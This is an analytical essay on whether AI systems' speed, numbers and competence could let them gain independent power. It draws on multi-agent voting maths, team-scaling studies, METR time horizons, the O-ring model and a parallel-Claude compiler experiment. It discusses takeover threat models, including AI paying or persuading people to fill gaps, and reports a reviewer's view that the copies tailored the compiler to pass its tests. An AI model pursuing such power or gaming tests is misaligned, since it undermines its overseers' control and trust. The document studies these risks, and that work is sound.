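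On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. Researchers had worked on this problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower bounds on how much computation a certain matrix calculation needs. The two companies' systems solved the problem at about the same time, which suggests that leading models had recently become good enough to do it. But news of one effort could have prompted the other, as happened with Navier–Stokes.

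### Why votes stop improving

Many questions have no checker like Lean, so people sometimes ask several copies and take the average or most common answer. This helps more when the copies make different mistakes.

Suppose $N$ copies each estimate a number. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors has $N$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each copy, and $N(N-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

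$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent copies would have a variance of $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of copies, the number of independent copies that would provide as much information:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of copies can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many run. If $\rho$ is 0.2, thirty copies count as 4.4 and a million count as just under 5.

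| Correlation between copies | 30 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The variance of the average can also be split into two parts:

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}$$

The second part comes from random slips, such as a copy dropping a digit in a long sum. Other copies are unlikely to drop the same digit, so this part shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The first part comes from errors that all the copies share, such as a false belief or a gap that training left in the weights, and it stays the same size however many copies there are.

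Taking a majority vote among copies improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right, but reduces it on questions the model usually gets wrong. If 101 independent copies answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

This is why a checker helps much more than a vote on a hard problem. When one try in a thousand succeeds, the correct answer loses every vote, but a checker will still find it. The limit of $1/\rho$ applies to averages and votes, not to a search that needs only one success. Shared errors can still ruin such a search, because the same gap in the weights can make $p$ tiny for every copy.

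### Experiments with teams of models

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the effective size of teams of 1 to 30 agents. Each agent first answered a question alone, then went through two rounds of seeing the other agents' answers and revising its own. For comparison, some agents saw only their own earlier answer and others saw answers to unrelated questions. The tests included 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, 198 graduate-level science questions and 1,017 arithmetic word problems.

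In the main experiments, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B, debating teams had an effective size of at most about 1.2 on the multiple-choice and science questions, and 1.8 on the word problems. Thirty agents that debated the multiple-choice questions gave no more variety of answers than a single agent. On the word problems, thirty agents that didn't see one another's answers reached an effective size of about 6, but some of that variety consisted of different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether the agents were right or wrong together, the effective size reached a limit with or without debate.

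They also found that the correlation between agents can fall as a team grows. On the word problems without debate, it fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.25}$. If that trend continued far beyond the thirty agents tested, a million copies would have an effective size of about 75 to 95, which is far above 1.8 but still very small for a million copies.

Debate did correct some mistakes. On the word problems, the share of agents that switched from a wrong answer to a right one was 8 percentage points higher than the share that switched from right to wrong. But agents improved about as much when they only reread their own answers or saw unrelated answers, so the improvement seems to come mostly from taking a second look. Among the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different model families raised the ceiling.

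Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for mixed teams in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested voting and debating teams on seven benchmarks, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Even giving agents different personas (descriptions of who to act as) helped somewhat. On school arithmetic problems, eight agents with different personas got 93.7% right by voting, compared with 89.7% for sixteen with the same persona.

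Yang and colleagues explain this by counting independent lines of reasoning. In their model, each new line uncovers a fixed share $\alpha$ of the evidence still missing, so the missing evidence shrinks as $(1-\alpha)^K$, where $K$ is the number of lines. This has the same form as the chance that every try fails, but the exponent counts different lines of reasoning instead of copies, so sixteen agents that reason alike add little to $K$.

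Adding copies to a team may not help, and can even make it less accurate. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds, taking turns and reading everything said before. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall as copies were added. In one experiment, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got 61% of abstract algebra questions right with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Teams of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models never did reliably better than a single copy.

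The exact position of the peak isn't very reliable. Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and ran each test three times, which makes 51 answers, so the drop from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers. The broader decline is easier to believe because it appeared in several subjects. It also appeared when the researchers added filler text to keep the total length constant, so long text can't be the only cause.

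Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 200 times as many parameters as the models in Yang and colleagues' tests. Bertalanič and Fortuna included a model with 32 billion parameters and Google's lightweight Gemini Flash-Lite, but no top model. Copies of a stronger model probably still share errors, since they have the same weights, but the correlation could be quite different. It can also rise because the copies agree on correct answers, which they will do more often if they are nearly always right.

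### Dividing the work

Copies that think alike are less of a problem when each works on something different. Dividing the work this way requires a job that can be split into parts and a way to combine the results.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team of agents. It tested 260 combinations, using six kinds of task and nine commercial models of varying strength from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing.

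Teams of agents improved most over a single agent in financial analysis, scoring 80.8% higher when a coordinating agent could hand out separate questions and combine the answers. On web research, agents that exchanged information directly scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower.

Errors spread easily through a team. If each step in a chain of twenty has a 5% chance of error, only 36% of attempts avoid mistakes entirely. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the agents' work. So even when copies divide the work, the value of adding more depends heavily on checking.

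Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. These tasks left less room for improvement, and coordination still added overhead. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the researchers' statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance.

Kim and colleagues held total computing constant, so each agent in a team had less of it than an agent working alone. Their results are good evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of computing. They are weaker evidence about a company that pays for thousands of extra copies, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, or about a large software project such as the compiler that sixteen copies of Claude wrote.

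Searching a large database is a nearly ideal job for many copies because agents can read different parts without waiting for one another. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The discovery includes repeated stretches of DNA resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that there were around 950 agents. They searched for 21 hours, so one agent doing the same work would have needed about 2.3 years.

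Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that a single agent noticed the repeats by eye. If that agent was the only one to read the relevant stretch of DNA, the other 949 were useful because nobody knew in advance where to look. If several agents read it and only one noticed the repeats, the extra copies were useful because they gave more chances to notice them. Either way, the find did not depend on hundreds of agents reasoning together.

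How much the agents did on their own is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery and describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic has said it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

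If scientists told the agents what sort of pattern to look for, running many copies mainly saved reading time. But if the agents decided for themselves that the repeats were worth pursuing, at least one copy showed some scientific judgement, and running many applied that judgement to more material.

No software can check whether the find matters, either, the way Lean can check a proof. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and learning that will take laboratory work. In an earlier project, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, and tests by outside laboratories found designs that worked for 14 of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Such tests still take weeks, however many copies of Claude work on the designs.

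## Does power depend on a threshold of general competence?

On both the multiplier and threshold views, extra copies of an AI system help little with the parts of a job that no copy can do. The views differ on how power grows as the copies improve. On the multiplier view, the power of a million copies grows steadily with their competence, while on the threshold view it stays close to zero through most of the improvement and then rises steeply.

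One formula can express both. Let $P$ be what the copies can bring about without help from people, with $N$, $s$ and $c$ standing for copies, speed and competence as before:

$$P = N \times s \times c^k$$

The exponent $k$ is roughly the number of different things that have to go right together. When $k$ is 1, this is the multiplier formula, and a 10% gain in competence adds 10% to $P$. When $k$ is 20, the same gain multiplies $P$ by 6.7, and a rise in $c$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by about 127,000. $P$ rises smoothly in this version, and the "threshold" is only the stretch where the curve is steep. A stricter version would have an actual discontinuity, but most arguments for the threshold view need only the steep curve.

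### How steady progress can produce a sharp rise

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right with probability $r$ finishes the job with probability $r^{100}$. That is 0.6% when $r$ is 95%, 37% when it is 99%, and 90% when it is 99.9%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
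| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 95% to 99.9% takes a system from nearly always failing the 100-step job to nearly always succeeding, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. This is because each tenfold drop in the error rate lets the system do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success, as the last column shows.

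Running more copies is a poor substitute for making each copy more reliable. Suppose each copy has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and a perfect checker picks out any copy that finishes the job. One copy then has an even chance of completing a job of about 14 steps, and a million copies have an even chance of completing one of about 280 steps. A single copy could match the million if its error rate per step fell from 5% to 0.25%.

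The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the system never recovers from an error. The second assumption is often false in real work. If a system makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its lasting error rate is 0.5%, and it finishes the 100-step job 61% of the time instead of 0.6%. If it repairs 98% of its mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time. A system could therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding by learning to catch and fix its mistakes, without getting better at the individual steps.

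It is also doubtful that failures are independent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives some support to the step-by-step picture, since agents at that time seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than doing any one of them. But in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, so if each run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would show all successes or all failures. Much of the failure must come from the model lacking something a particular task needs, which more care or more attempts won't fix.

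### A compiler written by sixteen copies

An experiment from February 2026 comes closer than most to testing copies of different competence on the same job. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes giving sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of writing a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to compile Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processors, along with several well-known databases and the game Doom.

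Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, produced one that could compile some.

This fits the threshold view, at least for compilers, but the comparison is informal. Carlini doesn't report how many copies the earlier models had, or whether more copies of Opus 4.5 would eventually have produced a compiler that could compile Linux. Compiling Linux is also a pass-or-fail test. A compiler with ten remaining faults and one with a thousand may both fail, so a steady fall in the number of faults would look like a sudden jump in ability.

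The copies also needed more human help than one might infer from the numbers. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment. When the copies started on Linux, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini worked out how to divide the problem, which the copies had not done. He used GCC, an established compiler, for most of Linux and gave Claude's compiler a random selection of the files, so that different copies could find different bugs.

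The finished compiler needed GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults but mostly couldn't, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

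Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him calling it "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Lattner thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than building general tools, and he saw this as a sign of a wider weakness at open-ended generalisation. His criticism applies to the set-up as well as the model, because tests were nearly all the guidance the copies had. Several stronger models have come out since, so these particular faults are weak evidence of what sixteen copies could write now.

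### How long a task can models finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle longer tasks. METR tests a model on timed tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time skilled people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Human time serves here as a measure of a task's difficulty, not of how long the model spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

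Time horizons don't treat work that could be split among copies as one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Time horizons therefore track much of the competence that extra copies can't easily replace.

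A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Opus 4.5 at the end of that year and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements, which exceeded that guess, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year.

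The individual figures are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, partly because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model. Of the 31 tasks in that suite that took eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but people's times on such tasks are even harder to estimate. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

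When the time a task takes humans grows by equal factors, its difficulty for AI may not grow by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A modest gain in ability could quickly take a model from 3 minutes to 30 and look like a breakthrough on a chart of time horizons.

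On the trend line there is no sudden jump, yet a smooth trend of this kind can still bring one. Suppose fatal errors arrive at a constant rate, so that a model with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through 40 hours of work, 25% for 80 hours, and so on. A project that takes a person a year needs about 2,000 hours, or fifty such periods in a row, and the model's chance of completing it is

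$$0.5^{50} \approx 10^{-15}.$$

| 50% time horizon | Chance of completing a 2,000-hour project |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | almost 0 |
| 250 hours | 0.4% |
| 500 hours | 6% |
| 1,000 hours | 25% |
| 2,000 hours | 50% |
| 4,000 hours | 71% |

Going from 250 hours to 4,000 takes four doublings, or a little over 14 months at the current pace. Someone who watched only year-long projects would see AI look useless for years and then become competent within about a year. This assumes a constant error rate, which is a simplification, and a trend that may not last, but neither assumption involves an abrupt change.

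### The gap between tests and real work

A model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do any week of office work. METR's tasks are comparable to work that a new employee or freelance contractor could do without knowing the project. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

The companies' own records suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from models' general test scores. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that forecasters who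 extend METR's chart are badly overestimating real ability. These ratios compare two different kinds of work, and employees may save their messier problems for the model, but that alone can't explain a factor of 30.

Epoch AI tried the leading models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This may be partly because models misunderstand the assignment. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

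### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can learn only from the text in its current session.

Models have recently become very good at learning unfamiliar tasks within a session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. When it launched, Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.5%, R&D World reports. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. The designers had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could win the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

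But the model achieved that score with software from OpenAI that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With the standard software and the same weights, it scored 62.7%, so more than a third of its performance depended on preserving that reasoning.

Passing the lesson to other copies is harder. In the compiler experiment, every session began with no memory of the project, and the copies spent a lot of time working out its current state. Carlini had them keep detailed notes and progress files for the next copy. Notes work, as they do for people, but they take time to read and leave out whatever the writer didn't think to mention.

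If copies could pool experience directly, increasing $N$ would also increase $c$. A thousand copies working for one day accumulate a thousand working days, about four years of one person's experience. If each copy could start the next day with all of that experience, a large enough group might master a job in a week. Adding copies today increases the amount of work done, but skill stays roughly fixed until developers raise it, mainly by training a new model. Of the abilities that today's systems lack, shared learning would be the most likely to make power jump suddenly rather than rise steeply, because each added copy would make the others more skilled.

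### Judging which research is worth doing

Research judgement matters because a system that improves AI by itself would have to choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers preferred. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and on which the researchers felt confident.

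The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models at long practical tasks, scored near chance. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the test shows no clear progress from one generation to the next, even though time horizons doubled at least twice.

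The test is imperfect evidence that AI systems lack competence. It measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and Baig and colleagues then selected the cases where people agreed. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which suggests that part of its difficulty with the other pairs came from how the test presented them.

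METR has found a similar weakness using other methods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. These two findings about evaluation design seem to conflict, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. Models' judgement seems to be improving on some tasks but to lag well behind their programming on all of them.

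### Acting in the physical world

Chips fail and have to be replaced. An AI system without robots to do this work depends on people to keep it running, however capable it is at tasks done on a computer.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, on ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model that wasn't built to control robots, but far too low for one to run a data centre unattended, because a robot that failed four times in ten would soon create more repair work than it completed. The tasks would also be harder in a real building than in simulation.

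Progress in robotics has been uneven. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks five robot tests. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Tasks that need precision showed no measurable progress for a year before a large jump. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a man who had set them a series of hard tasks, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

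### Why one weak link can hold back a whole job

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in the cold. Thousands of other parts had worked. The economist Michael Kremer took the name for a model of production in his 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. Leaving out machinery, output in his model is proportional to the product of how well the workers do each task:

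$$Y \propto q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

Each $q$ runs from 0 to 1. Because the terms multiply, a failure in one task wastes good work in all the others. Kremer also assumed that several poor workers can't replace one good worker at the same task, so the model suits copies that share a weakness.

Suppose a system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of a job's ten tasks and 20% of the time at the tenth. The product of its success rates is 18%. Perfecting the nine strong tasks would raise it only to 20%, but bringing the weak one up to 99% would raise it to 90%. If the system instead did all ten tasks at 50%, bringing one up to 99% would raise the product from 0.1% to 0.2%. That gain would go unnoticed, and it is hundreds of times smaller than the gain from the same skill when the other nine tasks are already at 99%.

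This is the $c^k$ formula with a reason for the exponent. It also explains how the multiplier and threshold views could both be right about today's systems. When people work alongside a model, they take over the tasks it does badly, so any improvement on the other tasks is immediately useful and the value of the model's work grows fairly smoothly. To have independent power, a system must do all the tasks itself or find someone who will. Its independent power can therefore stay near zero until it improves at the last task holding it back, and AI could do nine tenths of a firm's work in the year before it could run the firm.

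Some evidence from AI research counts against giving weak links too much weight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the development of new models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explains most of the difference, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If poor research judgement were a weak link for AI development as a whole, AI should have helped much less.

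Anthropic's researchers probably still supply the judgement, so this is evidence about AI working with people rather than AI alone. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

### Did humans cross a threshold in culture?

Defenders of the threshold view usually point to human history. People build on earlier generations' knowledge far more than any other animal does. On this account, our ancestors became slightly better at learning from one another, knowledge began to accumulate, and human power grew as a result.

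A simple model shows how a small difference could matter so much. Suppose each generation keeps a share $f$ of what the last one knew and adds new knowledge equal to a share $g$ of it. Then

$$K_{t+1} = (f+g)\,K_t,$$

where $K_t$ is the knowledge of generation $t$. If $f+g$ is 0.99, knowledge shrinks to 37% of its starting level after a hundred generations. If it is 1.01, knowledge grows 2.7-fold in that time, and about 21,000-fold after a thousand generations. Two species that differ by only two percentage points end up in different worlds. This is a true threshold, at $f+g=1$, and no amount of cleverness in a single lifetime makes up for being below it.

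Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, agrees that language and cumulative technology separate people from chimpanzees but disputes what people infer from this about AI. He argues that these were steps from nothing to something, which no later species or machine can repeat. They also unfolded gradually. Early humans presumably had about the same ability to learn physics as people now, but there was no physics to learn until thousands of years of culture had produced it. Human power came from interaction between brains, so we shouldn't expect a single machine with a better brain to achieve the same result.

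Crossing a threshold in the rate of growth needn't change anything visible at the time, so the objection that the rise was gradual is weaker than it looks. At $f+g=1.01$, for example, knowledge takes about 70 generations to double. The gradual history does refute the idea that a cleverer brain brought power at once.

Vinding's other point is a stronger objection to the comparison with AI. Language models start with an enormous share of what humanity has written down, so they have already taken, through human work, the step that chimpanzees never took. Their $f$ is high, at least for written knowledge, but they still add little of their own outside fields such as mathematics, where a checker can confirm new results. What they do add reaches later models mostly when developers choose to train on it. If the human case is a guide, the development to watch for is AI systems building on one another's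 work without people selecting what to keep. Each generation in that process could take a day, compared with 25 years for humans.

Vinding also doubts that ability rises sharply around the human level. Computers first beat novices at chess in the 1950s and needed four more decades, and about a million times more computing power, to beat the world champion. Human ability in chess therefore covers a wide range, which machines crossed slowly, though he accepts that chess is a narrow example. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, by contrast, the leading models went from below 1% to 99.9% in months.

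### One threshold or many?

The evidence from 2026 looks more like many local thresholds than a single general one. In one compiler project, one model was the first to pass test suites and the next was the first to build Linux, but neither could produce the last piece of start-up code. Models went from almost no success at learning new games to almost perfect performance. Even the best model scored little better than chance at judging research proposals. Epoch AI examined whether progress has sped up and found an acceleration on three measures. These are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies can use the results for training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that lack easy checks.

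Local thresholds spread over several years add up to a fairly smooth rise in how much useful work AI does with people. They could still produce one late jump in what AI does alone, if independent power requires all of the abilities together. The apparent general threshold would then be the last of the local ones. But the list of necessary abilities isn't fixed, because a system could pay or persuade people to do what it can't. A system that could earn money and manage contractors might not need robots. Each ability it can get from people shortens the list, which lowers $k$ and makes the rise in what it does alone earlier and less steep.

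Like any appeal to missing competence, the threshold view can be tested only if its defenders commit to specific levels of competence and give up each one that systems pass without gaining power. Models have now explored an unfamiliar environment as efficiently as a person and completed a week-long software task. Both were plausible thresholds, but passing them did not give models independent power. A better candidate is meeting an employer's ordinary standard across a whole job, as in Hong's test at Epoch, which no model has done.

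Researchers can also test the shape of the curve without specifying a threshold. They could give each new model the same set of long jobs, with the same number of copies and no human help, and record both the share of individual tasks it gets right and the share of whole jobs it finishes. If a 10% gain in correct tasks brings a 10% gain in finished jobs, $k$ is near 1 and the multiplier view is right about that kind of work. If it doubles the number of finished jobs, $k$ is about 7, and each of the last few points of competence will matter far more than an earlier one. The experiment would measure only what a system can finish alone, not whether its owner would let it keep the result.

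## Is it too early to tell?

No AI model yet meets an employer's ordinary standard across a whole job. If speed and copyability bring power only to systems that can do that, their effect has hardly been tested, and the absence of dominant AI systems in December 2026 is weak evidence that these advantages don't lead to dominance.

People who think it is too early to judge may mean that AI systems still lack the necessary competence, or that they have it but it needs time to take effect. Researchers can test for missing competence now, but they can only judge a delay by waiting or by finding earlier cases in which a powerful new ability took a long time to change anything.

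### Early humans and electric motors

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago. For the first 96% of the species' history, people lived in small groups by hunting and gathering. An observer who judged human intelligence by its visible results at nearly any point in that time would have badly underrated it. But people had probably helped to kill off many of Australia's large animals more than 40,000 years ago, so they had some power over other species well before they farmed or built cities.

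The human case makes a delay believable, but we can't use it to estimate how long AI's would last, because the causes of the human delay mostly don't apply. Language models inherited much of the knowledge that early people had to build up, and their numbers grow as fast as companies can install chips. But no better organised species owned early humans, decided what work to give them or kept what they made, so AI systems may have more to overcome in that respect than people did.

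Electrification is a more recent precedent. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David looked to the history of electric power for an explanation of why computers had done so little for productivity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. David linked electrification to about half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

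Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts running through every floor. Owners who switched early often put a large electric motor where the engine had been and left everything else alone, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the factory could then be a light single-storey building laid out in the order of the work. Most owners waited for their old factory to wear out rather than tear down a working one.

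Companies that add a chatbot to an office designed for people may be at the same stage as factories that ran on a single big motor. But AI needs much less rebuilding than a factory did, since a new model reaches its users through software and computers they already have. The bigger flaw in the comparison is that David was explaining why a technology took so long to benefit its owners. Electric motors came to run nearly every factory, but the owners stayed in control. The history of electricity is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to come late, but it doesn't suggest that AI systems will become independent.

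### Seven million working years

AI systems work fast and in large numbers, so calendar time may understate how many chances they have had to gain power. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI amounts to 7 million working years every year, or closer to 10 million if a person works 250 days a year and the models work all 365. Most estimates of the world's population when farming began fall between 1 and 10 million, so one company's models may now do about as much work in a year as all of humanity did then. The objection is that if speed and numbers were going to bring AI systems power, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

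Even at face value, the total is small compared with human prehistory. If only 100,000 people, a deliberately low figure, were alive on average during the 288,000 years before farming, they lived a combined 29 billion years. At 7 million a year, OpenAI's models would need about 4,000 years to match that.

The better reply is that little of this experience carries over from one copy to another, because the copies' weights stay fixed while they run. After a year, seven million digital workers would mostly still work as they did on their first day, while seven million people would each have gained a year's experience and could teach one another.

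Some experience does carry over when developers train a new model partly on what earlier ones wrote, but there have not been many such steps so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. By comparison, humans went through about 11,500 generations of 25 years each before they farmed.

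Working years are more relevant if what matters is the number of chances and not the build-up of skill. Let $q$ be the chance that, in one working year, some copy both tries to gain power of its own and succeeds. After $n$ independent working years without a success, values of $q$ that would make this outcome less than 5% likely look doubtful. The limit comes from

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

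With $n$ at 7 million, $q$ is probably below about 1 in 2.3 million. But copies with the same weights are not independent, and a session spent summarising emails gives a model almost no chance to gain power. If the 7 million years contained only a thousand real opportunities, the upper limit would be 3 in 1,000 per opportunity, which is not very reassuring. The count also has to start again with each more capable model.

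### What can the absence of dominance prove?

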